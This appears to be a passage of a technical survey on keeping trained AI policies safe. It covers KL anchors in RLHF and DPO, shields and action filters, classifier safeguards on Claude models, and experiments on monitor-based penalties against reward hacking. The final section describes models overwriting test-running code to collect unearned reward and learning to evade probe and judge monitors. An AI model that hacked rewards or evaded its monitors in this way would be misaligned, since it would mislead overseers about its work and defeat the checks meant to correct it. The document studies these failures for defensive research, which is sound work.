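Raising the probability of an unsafe shortcut from 0.1% to 50% raises its log-odds from −6.91 to 0, which requires a reward advantage of 6.91β. That is about 0.69 at β = 0.1 and 0.069 at β = 0.01. If passing a test earns 1 and failing earns 0, then at β = 0.01 a shortcut that improves the chance of passing by seven percentage points goes from one attempt in a thousand to one in two.

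| Probability in the reference policy | Price of 50%, β = 0.1 | Price of 50%, β = 0.01 | Price of 99%, β = 0.1 | Price of 99%, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.46 | 0.046 | 0.92 | 0.092 |
| 0.1% | 0.69 | 0.069 | 1.15 | 0.12 |
| One in a million | 1.38 | 0.14 | 1.84 | 0.18 |

Making the action a thousand times rarer in the starting policy, from 0.1% to one in a million, only doubles the penalty for raising its probability to 50%. Raising β tenfold multiplies that penalty by ten, but it does the same to the penalty for every other change, including the improvements that training is meant to produce.

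GX-Chen and colleagues checked the relation in a small simulation. One group of outputs had a reward of 0.75 and another had a reward of 1, but the reference policy gave the first group a higher log-probability, about −4.05 compared with −5.95. Dividing the difference in reward by the difference in log-probability gives a predicted switch from the first group to the second at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In the simulation, the preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

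Fixing the distance instead of β limits how far the policy can move from the original model. Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 8 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) in one test. Raising a behaviour's probability from p to 1 takes −log p nats, so on a single prompt, 8 nats would be enough to guarantee any behaviour the original model showed more than about once in 3,000 attempts.

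### Why the price is hardly ever infinite

The table doesn't cover actions that the reference policy never takes. Giving an action zero probability in the reference policy would work like a filter that no finite reward could override, because the best policy multiplies the reference probability by exp(r/β), and zero times any finite number is zero. As p approaches zero, log(p/(1−p)) falls without limit, so the reward needed to offset it grows without limit. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, which uses the same kind of penalty for leaving a default policy, explicitly requires that actions with zero probability under the default policy keep zero probability.

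Neural policies rarely contain such a zero. A language model gives every possible next token a score, exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, and an exponential is always positive. Cha and Cho likewise note that behaviour a model has almost forgotten has a very low probability, but rarely exactly zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every action some probability, so does the optimal policy. The paper presents this as protection against collapsing onto a single answer, but it also means that an anchor can penalize a dangerous action but can't rule it out.

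### Adding up the penalty over tokens

Computing the KL divergence exactly would mean summing over every possible response. In practice the training program samples a response from the current model and looks up the probability of each token in both models. The charge for a token, given the tokens before it, is

β × [log q(token) − log p₀(token)]

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward model's score usually comes at the end of the response, while the penalties for departing from the starting policy apply to individual tokens.

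Suppose that at some point the reference policy would choose an unsafe token 0.1% of the time and the current model chooses it half the time. With β = 0.1, each unsafe token receives a penalty of 0.62, and each safe one receives a credit of 0.07 because the current model chooses it less often than the reference would. Together, the penalty and credit make up the 0.69 difference shown in the table.

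The penalty for departing from the reference policy is summed over tokens, so a departure that depends on one token is penalized only once. If the reference policy would rarely begin a dangerous command but would nearly always finish one it had begun, only the first token incurs a large penalty. The size of the penalty depends on how unlikely the departure was, regardless of how much harm it does.

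Small choices in the code can change what the anchor does. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two formulas for the penalty, given here without the factor β. K1 is the difference of logarithms above. K3 is s − 1 − log s, where s is the reference probability divided by the current one. Developers often prefer K3 because it varies less from sample to sample. Both average to the correct KL divergence. A program can subtract either one from the reward or add it directly to the loss, the quantity that training differentiates and reduces.

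Of the four combinations, only K1 in the reward pushes the weights in the right direction on average. K1 in the loss gives no push on average. The reference probabilities don't depend on the weights being trained, so they drop out of the derivative, and the rest averages to zero because the model's probabilities always sum to one. A developer could therefore log sensible KL values for the whole run even though the penalty wasn't restraining the model.

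Shah and colleagues then trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. K1 in the loss made several runs unstable, and K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, and K1 in the reward was more accurate. With β = 0.05, its average relative lead in accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For the Llama model, the leads were 16% and 4%. The study did not test safety.

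### The two directions of the penalty

GRPO popularized the version with K3 in the loss. This version is stable because, according to Shah and colleagues, it follows the gradient of a *forward* KL divergence at each token. The penalty described so far is the *reverse* KL divergence, KL(q ‖ p₀), which averages over what the trained policy does. The forward divergence, KL(p₀ ‖ q), averages over what the reference would do. It matters to a safety prior because it grows when the trained policy stops doing some of what the reference would do.

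If an unsafe action has reached a probability of 50%, the reverse divergence is 2.76 when the reference policy gave that action 0.1%, and 6.2 when the reference gave it one in a million. The forward divergence is about 0.69 in both cases, so it barely depends on how rare the action used to be.

GX-Chen and colleagues derive the best policy under a forward penalty:

p(a) = β × p₀(a) / (Λ − r(a))

where Λ is a constant, higher than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. With two actions, the price of reaching 50% is then about 2β, whether the reference probability was one in a thousand or one in a million. Even a zero doesn't hold. If an output that the reference policy never produces earns more than all the others, the forward optimum can still give it probability, because the forward average puts no weight on it.

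The one strength of a forward penalty is that it resists the complete loss of a safe behaviour. When an action starts at a probability of 0.1%, raising it to any level below about 89% takes a smaller reward advantage under a forward penalty than under a reverse one. Above that level it takes a larger one, and reaching 99% takes about 100β, compared with 11.5β under a reverse penalty. But an agent that takes an unsafe action half the time is already a failure, so the reverse direction suits a safety prior better. Developers who adopted GRPO's usual penalty may have got a forward penalty without meaning to.

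### The anchor inside direct preference optimization

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers with neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning, yet it contains the same anchor. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take the formula for the best policy and solve it for the reward:

r(a) = β log(p(a)/p₀(a)) + β log Z

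Read this way, any policy is the best one for some reward, and the first term is its *implicit reward*. The usual model of human preferences assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The term β log Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Training can then fit the policy directly to the comparisons by minimizing

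−log σ(β log[q(w)/p₀(w)] − β log[q(l)/p₀(l)])

where w is the preferred answer, l is the rejected one, and σ converts any number into a probability.

The loss measures change relative to the reference policy, so a model can do well on it and still favour the worse answer. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) measured how often this happens. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model ranked 72% of answer pairs correctly, but the model itself gave the better answer a higher probability in only 49.5% of pairs, up from 43.5% before training. With a weaker anchor (β = 0.005), it did so in 70% of pairs. A strong anchor preserves the reference policy's bad preferences as well as its good ones.

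Someone who tunes β for helpfulness alone would choose a weak anchor, close to the point of failure. On an instruction-following test, the Mistral model scored 14.0 at β = 0.1, 16.3 at 0.01 and 12.4 at 0.005. A second model, Tulu 2, did best at 0.02 and produced degenerate output at 0.005.

DPO also constrains the model to stay near its starting policy on fewer responses than RLHF does. RLHF computes the penalty on the model's own samples, so it can penalize a departure wherever the model makes one, while DPO compares the two policies only on the responses in its dataset. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that if the dataset covers the possible responses poorly, the divergence elsewhere can grow without limit. DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the fit is exact for every possible response, which the paper calls unrealistic.

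### Which policy to trust

All of this protects whatever the reference policy does. That policy is usually the supervised model, chosen for reasons that have little to do with safety. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to keep the trained policy in the region where the reward model had seen examples, and Rafailov and colleagues used the supervised model because it had generated the answers that people compared. A raw pretrained model would be a poor reference for safety because it tends to reproduce the offensive and dishonest text in its training data, as Korbak and colleagues point out. Developers who want more safety from the reference policy have to make that policy safer first, possibly as early as pretraining.

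A reference policy can also lack good behaviour. Developers often *distil* a large model by training a smaller one to imitate it, then use the smaller model as the reference for preference training. Cha and Cho argue that distillation keeps common behaviours and drops rare ones, and that the penalty for departing from the reference then discourages restoring them. This penalty doesn't distinguish good behaviour from bad, so it is as large for restoring a rare but important warning as for adopting an equally rare unsafe shortcut. In Cha and Cho's experiments with the small SmolLM2 language models, distilling before preference training led to lower reward and less of the target behaviour than distilling after it.

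A reference policy with too narrow a spread of actions also causes trouble. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this with a policy whose average action earned 60% of the best possible return, keeping that average fixed while narrowing the spread around it. As the spread shrank towards zero, the KL term and the gradients exploded, and learning slowed or failed. A policy fitted to a few careful demonstrations can easily be this narrow, because the demonstrations provide no evidence about actions the demonstrators never took.

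A more capable model only sometimes works as the anchor. Liu and colleagues tried two as references for DPO, and these helped only when they resembled the model being trained, probably in architecture or pretraining data. They measured instruction following rather than safety, but a developer still can't assume that the most trustworthy model available will work as an anchor for a different one.

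## The case for filtering actions

A safe starting policy can make a dangerous action very rare, but training will make it more likely if it earns enough reward. An action filter can block the action entirely, because the filter is a separate component that training doesn't change. For example, a filter on a delivery drone can block any move that would take it into a wall. It works on the first flight, when the policy is still random, whereas a penalty for crashing has no effect until the drone has crashed. The filter still works on the millionth flight, when the policy may have learned that cutting close to walls saves time.

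Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) that engineers can often state and enforce a critical safety rule even when the learning algorithm is too complicated to analyse. Their shield monitors only the agent's inputs and outputs. In one test, they added it to an existing network that played the submarine game Seaquest, and it overrode only moves that would have broken either of two rules about when to surface. The submarine never broke either rule, and the network learned to play as well as it did without the shield.

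### How a shield is built

Alshiekh and colleagues start from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment. They write the rule in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, in which G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. It must never overflow or run dry, so the rule includes G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). To limit wear, the inlet valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. For closing, with one step per second, that becomes

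G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it has to stay closed for the two steps after that.

The model lists the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The model leaves out the heater's energy use, which the agent is supposed to learn for itself.

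A program then combines the rule and the model into a game between the agent and the environment. At each turn, the environment can do anything the model permits, and the agent sets the valve. The agent loses if the rule is ever broken. The program looks for the *winning region*, the set of states from which the agent can keep to the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits exactly the actions certain to keep the agent inside that region.

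The game for the tank has 602 states. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could flow in and none would flow out. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything seen so far, the action could lead to a violation that the agent couldn't reliably prevent later.

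### A drone on a grid

The winning region is easiest to find by working backwards from the accidents, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* does for its delivery drone. A smaller grid shows the method. Its columns run from 1 in the west to 5 in the east, and its rows from A in the south to D in the north. A building fills cells 5A, 5B and 5C. The drone can move one cell north or east, but on either move a southwest wind may carry it one cell northeast instead.

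The procedure starts with a list of the three building cells. Each round adds every cell from which both moves could end in a listed cell, until no more cells qualify. The first round adds 4A and 4B. From 4A, for example, flying north could end in 5B and flying east could end in 5A. Cell 4C stays off the list because flying north from there always clears the roof. The second round adds 3A, since north could end in 4B and east could end in 4A. The third round adds nothing, so every cell off the list is in the winning region.

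| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | both moves | both moves | both moves | both moves | both moves |
| C | both moves | both moves | both moves | north only | building |
| B | both moves | both moves | north only | lost | building |
| A | both moves | north only | lost | lost | building |

In the cells marked "lost", the drone hasn't crashed, but nothing it does can guarantee that it will avoid a crash. The shield blocks the move east from cell 2A, even though the drone is still three columns from the building. A filter that checked only one move ahead would let the drone fly into 4A, where it would have no safe move left.

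### Masking, replacement and projection

A filter can give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or correct the agent's choice afterwards. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts these methods into three kinds. Let f(s, a) be 1 if the filter can verify that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise, and let p(a|s) be the agent's policy.

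*Masking* acts before the choice. It removes the unverified actions and rescales the rest:

q(a|s) = f(s, a) × p(a|s) / Σ f(s, b) × p(b|s)

where the sum runs over all actions b.

*Replacement* lets the agent choose and then executes

a if f(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise

where ψ(s) is a substitute known to be safe. It can be a fixed emergency manoeuvre or a random draw from the verified actions.

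*Projection* executes the verified action closest to the one the agent chose, which is the a′ that minimizes

distance(a, a′) subject to f(s, a′) = 1

Suppose a policy flies east with probability 50%, flies north with 30% and hovers with 20%, and flying east is unsafe. Masking removes east and rescales the other probabilities, so north gets 60% and hovering 40%. Replacing every blocked move with hovering gives north 30% and hovering 70%, while replacing it with a safe action chosen uniformly at random gives 55% and 45%. Projection, which moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, suits continuous actions such as speed. If the safe limit is 8 metres per second, proposals of 9, 12 and 20 all become 8, so the agent tries the edge of the safe range far more often than its interior.

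The methods also have different requirements. Masking requires knowing a large part of the safe set at every step, because an agent limited to one or two verified actions has little to learn from. Replacement with an emergency manoeuvre requires only one safe action, which may be all there is time to compute. Projection requires a sensible measure of distance between actions, which may not exist when actions are discrete. Replacement and projection can be added to a finished policy, whereas masking has to be built into the learning algorithm. Several common algorithms already have masked versions.

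For a moving vehicle, a filter often checks that a proposed action is safe by searching for an escape plan. This is a sequence of later actions that would bring the vehicle to a state where a simple controller can keep it safe indefinitely, such as standing still. If the filter finds a plan, the vehicle takes the proposed action; otherwise, it follows the last plan the filter found.

### What the guarantee depends on

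The guarantee follows by induction. If the agent starts in a winning state, and every permitted action leads from a winning state to another one, the agent always stays in a winning state. This requires the filter to stay on and correctly identify the agent's current state. Krasowski and colleagues also require the model to be *conformant*, meaning that it covers everything the real system might do that matters for safety. The filter then never accepts an unsafe action, though it may reject some safe ones.

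Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that a shield for avoiding bad states keeps its guarantee if its model includes every transition that can really happen, even if the model also includes impossible ones and the probabilities are unknown. If someone adds a northwest wind to the grid that never blows, the shield will block more moves than it needs to, possibly all of them, but the drone won't crash. If someone leaves out the southwest wind, cell 4A looks safe because flying north seems to lead only to 4B. The shield then lets the drone fly up to the wall, where a gust can push it in. When the agent must also eventually reach a goal, invented transitions can do harm too, because the shield may rely on a route that doesn't exist.

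Carr and colleagues also deal with agents that can't tell exactly where they are. The filter tracks every state the agent might be in and permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. If a drone can't tell whether it is in 3B or 3C, the filter lets it fly only north, because that is the only direction that is safe from both.

A shield gives no warning when its model fails. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent wins the game if the environment does something the model ruled out, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. After that, the shield treats every action as safe. The safety rule can also be incomplete. A shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision", but it can't protect against a washing line the camera doesn't recognise or a hazard no one wrote down. Designers sometimes weaken the rule deliberately. Krasowski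 and colleagues note that work on self-driving cars often aims for *legal safety*, which doesn't count unavoidable accidents caused by other drivers as violations.

### Probabilistic and learned shields

Worst-case reasoning can leave an agent with no permitted actions, because almost any action could go wrong if every part failed at once. A *probabilistic shield* instead uses a probabilistic model and permits an action if the chance of an accident within a set number of steps (the horizon) stays below a limit.

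Suppose the wind on the grid pushes the drone off course 5% of the time. Flying east from 2A usually takes it to 3A, and from there it hits the building only if the wind pushes it off course on both of the next two moves north. The risk is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.24%, so a shield with a 3% limit permits a move that the absolute shield blocked. For flying east from 3B, the risk is 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%, so a shield with a 3% limit blocks the move, while one with a 5% limit permits it.

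These figures assume that the drone flies as safely as it can after the move, so the limit applies to each decision separately and not to the whole flight. A drone that took the 4.75% risk at ten buildings in a row would have about a 39% chance of crashing, even though the 5% shield had allowed every move. A shield could instead track the risks already taken, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* says that such shields are hard to compute and tend to be too cautious, because they block actions on account of past risks that caused no harm.

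The probabilities are often unknown. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that designers know which transitions are possible and has the shield estimate their probabilities while the agent trains. Each estimate is a range. If an action's estimated chance of leading to an accident is 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the 10% figure and permits it. As data accumulates, the ranges narrow and the two shields converge.

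However, if a cautious shield blocks an action because its estimate is uncertain, the agent never tries the action and the estimate stays uncertain. Brorholt and colleagues therefore have the agent pick at random from all actions, including blocked ones, in 5% of steps, so their design does not guarantee safety during training.

In a simulated task that rewards flying close to a gravity well, the final policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes without a shield, despite a penalty for crashing. With the learned shield, the rate was about 4%, close to the 4.5% for a shield given the true probabilities, but the learned shield's policy earned less than half as much reward. In an aircraft task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% limit. The shield rarely found an action within the limit, so it usually chose the one it estimated to be least risky, which favoured routes already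 familiar to the agent.

How far ahead the shield looked also mattered. In another task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. With a shield that looked 75 or fewer steps ahead, the policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, the same as with no shield. A shield that looked 100 steps ahead reduced the rate to zero.

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) proposes a shield that starts as an empty table. Whenever an agent makes a catastrophic mistake, the table records the state and the action, and no agent that shares the table can repeat it. This could be valuable for a fleet of cars, because one car's crash would keep the others from making the same mistake. But every kind of crash has to happen once, and something has to identify the action that caused it, which may have come long before the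 impact. The table is also useless where states never repeat exactly. A neural network trained on the recorded mistakes could generalize to similar states, but it could also fail to block a mistake that was already recorded.

### What a filter costs in reward

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training a policy behind a filter need not make it worse at its task, contrary to a long-standing criticism of filters. The theorem is about a *perfect* filter, which never lets an unsafe action through and never changes a safe one. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent inside the largest region where it can stay safe forever. Write F(s, a) for the action that the filter passes on when the agent proposes a in state s. To the agent, the filter is part of the world, so proposing a in state s produces the reward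 and next state that F(s, a) would produce.

The result follows from comparing the best policy that is always safe with the best policy in the filtered world. The filter never alters the safe policy's actions, so that policy earns the same reward in the filtered world as in the real one, and the best policy in the filtered world must do at least as well. Conversely, running any policy from the filtered world through the same filter in the real world produces a safe policy with the same reward, so it can't do better than the best safe policy. The two optima are therefore equal. Oh and colleagues also show that if training gets within some small amount of the filtered optimum, the policy and filter together are within the same amount of the best safe policy.

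The theorem requires every episode to start in the safe region, rewards to be bounded, and the environment and filter to stay fixed over time. The learning algorithm must be one that would converge without a filter, and the same filter must remain in place at deployment. The theorem describes the policy that training converges to but not how quickly it converges, and it compares that policy only with other safe policies. A policy that does not avoid crashes may earn more reward, as in the gravity task.

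A perfect filter usually can't be computed. Exact methods become impractical beyond about six continuous dimensions, and the driving simulator that Oh and colleagues used gives the agent more than 40. They trained neural networks to approximate the safe region and an emergency policy, then tested two filters. One relied on the network's estimate of whether a state was safe, and it allowed some violations, but fewer than either unfiltered baseline. The other simulated the emergency policy before each move to check that it would bring the car to a stop. It had no violations in two tasks with five runs each, and the filtered policies matched or beat the baselines on reward. Stopping is always safe for this car, but an aircraft has no equally simple fallback.

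If a filter is safe but too strict, then by the same argument training can still find the best policy the filter permits. The agent then loses reward because the filter blocks some safe actions.

### Filters around language models

Among language-model filters, tool permissions most resemble masking. A developer can let a coding agent read files but not delete them, cut it off from the internet, or require a person to approve each payment. The list of tools is finite, and the rule applies regardless of what the model writes. But the developer needs to have thought through what each permitted tool can do. An agent that may run any program it writes may be able to delete files without the delete command, and overlooking this is the same kind of error as leaving out the wind.

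When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it combined text classifiers with a form of replacement. The classifiers are separate AI systems that flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests instead, serving as the safe substitute ψ(s), and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A false alarm therefore gives the user a somewhat worse answer, which is better than a refusal. Anthropic also offers the same underlying model, with some of the filters lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders as Claude Mythos 5, so the restrictions on Fable 5 can't all be in the weights.

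There is no proof that these classifiers will block every attack. Testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal way past them, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule one out. Amazon researchers soon reported a narrower method. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocks that method more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests.

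Anthropic causes such false alarms on purpose by setting the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin. A shield with an imprecise model also blocks safe actions, but it never passes an unsafe one as long as the model covers everything that can actually happen. A classifier can also miss harmful requests, and a wider margin can reduce the number it misses but can't guarantee that it catches them all.

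### Why unsafe text is harder to define

Designers can define a collision, sensors can detect it, and the laws of physics determine which moves lead to it. But the harm from text usually happens later, through a person the model can't observe. The same explanation of a software flaw can help one reader repair it and another exploit it. Anthropic gives a similar example, in which Mythos 5 was good at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill helps in designing gene therapies and could also help in designing dangerous viruses.

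The worst-case reasoning that makes a shield trustworthy doesn't work for text. A shield is derived from a game in which the environment does the most harmful thing the model permits. If the environment is a reader who might do anything, almost every useful technical answer can lead to harm, and the winning region contains little more than small talk. A text filter must instead rely on estimates of the user's intentions, based on words that a malicious user can choose to evade it.

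It is also unclear what counts as a single action when an agent writes text. One token is rarely dangerous, and there are too many possible answers for a program to check in advance, as it can the cells of a grid. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 sequences of 100 tokens. A harmful project can also be split across several requests that each look innocent.

Developers therefore draw the boundary by judgement and move it as complaints and attacks come in. At the launch, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company was being deliberately cautious and expected to reroute fewer harmless requests over time. Two months later, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In September, the next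 version showed how an overly strict filter can hurt performance. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but the cybersecurity filters lowered Fable 5.1's score by about five points on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer terminal, because of their effect on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to a footnote in Anthropic's results cited in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026).

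## Does training learn to exploit the safety term?

When the safety term is part of the reward, training pushes the policy towards whatever the term scores well, including behaviour it scores well by mistake. The two-action example showed how much damage a blind spot can do, but it assumed that the blind spot existed and that the policy already used it occasionally. We need experiments to tell whether real monitors have such blind spots and whether ordinary training finds them.

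Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran the most thorough test so far in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three settings where the reward has a loophole, and added different monitors to see which would stop the model from using it. They ran every design with ten random seeds because the same design could lead to hacking on one seed and not on another.

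Most of the experiments use a coding setting with 992 medium and hard programming problems, of which the model solves about 20% at first. The model earns a reward of 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. Its code can also replace the function that runs the tests, so a wrong answer can earn the full 3.5. No prompt suggests doing this. Training lasts 400 steps of 256 responses each, and without a monitor, the model ended up hacking in every run.

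### What a monitor's accuracy should buy

The simplest remedy is to subtract 3 from any response the monitor flags, which cancels the reward for passing. Wong and colleagues first simulated monitors whose errors follow no pattern, by taking the true labels and flipping some at random. With 10% of the labels flipped, a hack escapes the penalty one time in ten, so on average it earns

0.1 × 3 + 0.5 = 0.8

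By the time hacking usually took off, the model was solving about 35% of problems honestly. If the monitor wrongly flags a tenth of honest attempts, an honest attempt earns

0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honesty pays better, and a monitor that is wrong 10% of the time should be good enough.

Wong and colleagues also tested two realistic monitors. One was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They had trained it on examples of deception from unrelated tasks. The other was a judge, the much larger model Qwen3 235B, which read each response along with a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. The table applies the same calculation to both, using their error rates before training.

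| Monitor | Hacks caught | Honest attempts flagged | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The probe missed about half of the hacks from the start, so hacking would have earned more reward than honesty even if the model had never learned to evade the probe. The judge is more informative. Before training, it left the rewards for hacking and honesty almost equal, whereas the simulated 70% monitor gave hacking a lead of 0.75. On these figures, the judge should have clearly outperformed that monitor. Yet Wong and colleagues found that the simulated monitors, including the 70% one, matched or beat the realistic ones at both suppressing hacking and preserving what the model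 learned about coding, so the judge must have become worse during training.

### How the monitors got worse

A monitor's accuracy can fall because the model changes what it writes, moving towards hacks that the monitor already misclassified. Wong and colleagues call this *semantic evasion*. If the monitor is a probe, the model's internal activations can also shift, so that text the probe would once have flagged now gets a low score. They call this *representation evasion* and measured it by scoring the same responses with both the original model's activations and the trained model's.

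In the runs with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first, and representation evasion followed once hacking was already common. The representations shifted mostly at the layer the probe was reading and at one nearby. An ordinary penalty was enough to cause this shift in these runs, although earlier work had suggested it wouldn't be, since the training signal contains only a number and no information about how the probe works.

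Hacks that got past the judge were more likely to include text that made them look like normal work, and several such features became far more common under monitoring than without it. Each feature correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, so no single trick explains the decline. What the model learned also worked on judges not used in training. Across three seeds, accuracy fell by 43% for the training judge and by 30% to 34% for three others, so a second judge of the same general kind is a poor check on the first. Wong and colleagues describe a related 2025 finding by OpenAI researchers that penalizing a model for signs of hacking in its chain of thought can fail to stop the hacking and make the reasoning less revealing.

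Accuracy before training poorly predicted which judge would remain effective through training. Qwen3 235B and the more capable GLM 5.1 scored almost the same on the initial benchmark, at 85.7% and 85.2%. After training, the model monitored by GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, versus 12.7% for the model monitored by Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen3 but hurt GLM.

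Wong and colleagues got much better results with a probe trained on the exact hack, using outputs from three unmonitored runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, there was no hacking and the activations didn't shift. On seven new seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the activations shifted as much as they had with the weaker probe.

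A run without hacking can still make its monitor less effective. In one run where the model never took up hacking, a very sensitive probe flagged about 60% of responses at first, all of them false alarms, and almost none by the end. But when Wong and colleagues tested the probe on known hacks before and after the run, the share it caught fell from 89% to 48%. Training had rewarded the model only for avoiding false alarms, but the same change also made real hacks harder to detect.

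### Stronger penalties, or none at all

If a weak penalty leaves hacking profitable, a designer can strengthen it. Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the monitor's sensitivity, and whether the penalty was all-or-nothing or rose gradually with the monitor's score. To compare the designs, they divided the average penalty in the first 20 steps by the rest of the reward. The higher this ratio, the less the model hacked (a correlation of −0.65). With probes, a higher ratio also went with more representation evasion, but this correlation was much weaker (−0.24, using a score that falls as evasion grows).

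Penalties of half the usual size didn't stop hacking at all, because a hack that is always caught would still earn 3.5 − 1.5 = 2, while an honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earns 1.55 on average. Even a perfect monitor would not have deterred hacking at that penalty, so the model had no need to evade detection.

At the other extreme, when a graded penalty could reach twice the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs *degenerated*, meaning that the model stopped solving problems and produced useless answers. A graded penalty lowers the reward for almost every response, so one that makes no attempt at the problem can score higher than the others in its group because it contains nothing for the monitor to penalize. GRPO then reinforces the empty answer, and such answers become more common. Wong and colleagues count this as a way of hacking the monitor. Degeneration was rare overall,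 occurring in 12 of 670 runs, and a few of those had other causes.

*Screening* avoids the penalty by dropping flagged responses from the update, so they neither push the policy nor count towards the group's average. With probes, this removed representation evasion completely, presumably because training no longer pushed the model away from whatever the probe detected. In some of these runs the model still hacked, using hacks the probe had missed from the start. A missed hack keeps its full reward of 3.5 under screening, as it does under a penalty. With judges, screening brought no benefit, which makes sense if most of a judge's weaknesses lie in the text and exist before training begins.

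Screening can fail even with perfect labels. When Wong and colleagues screened out every true hack, the model still learned to hack in four of the ten runs. They counted a response as a hack only if it replaced the test and its solution was wrong. Responses that replaced the test but also solved the problem therefore stayed in training and were rewarded. The model replaced the test more and more often, until it produced hacks faster than screening could contain them. A penalty on hacks would at least have discouraged the model from replacing the test.

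In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same mismatch in detectors. They trained some detectors on successful cheating and others on any attempt to cheat, then measured how often each scored an attempt above an honest solution to the same problem. On problems with editable tests, detectors trained on attempts did so 96% to nearly 100% of the time. Detectors trained on successes, whose training data labelled failed attempts as good behaviour, did so 13% to 65% of the time, where chance is 50%.

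### Easier problems

Making the training problems easier also reduced hacking, without any change to the monitor. Wong and colleagues made two easier training sets of the same size, with starting solve rates of 38% and 49% instead of 20%. On the easiest set, the model hacked in 60% of unmonitored runs, compared with 100% on the standard set, and hacking started about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the easy runs to 800 steps changed almost nothing, so the easier problems hadn't merely postponed hacking.

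The expected-reward calculation supports the same conclusion. If the penalty is 3 and the monitor errs equally often on hacks and honest work, honest work has a higher expected reward than hacking when the monitor's accuracy is above 1 − s/2, where s is the share of problems the model can solve. The monitor must be more than 90% accurate at a solve rate of 20%, but about 76% is enough at a solve rate of 49%.

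GRPO makes the difference larger, because the strength of each push depends on the rest of the group. The algorithm converts a reward into an *advantage* by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, work out the advantage of an uncaught hack when k of the K responses in a group pass and the rest fail:

√[(K − 1)(K − k) / (K × k)]

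Among 16 responses, a hack that is the only response to pass has an advantage of 3.75. If eleven other responses also pass, its advantage is 0.56. A successful hack on a problem the model can't solve therefore pushes the policy almost seven times as hard as one on a problem it usually solves.

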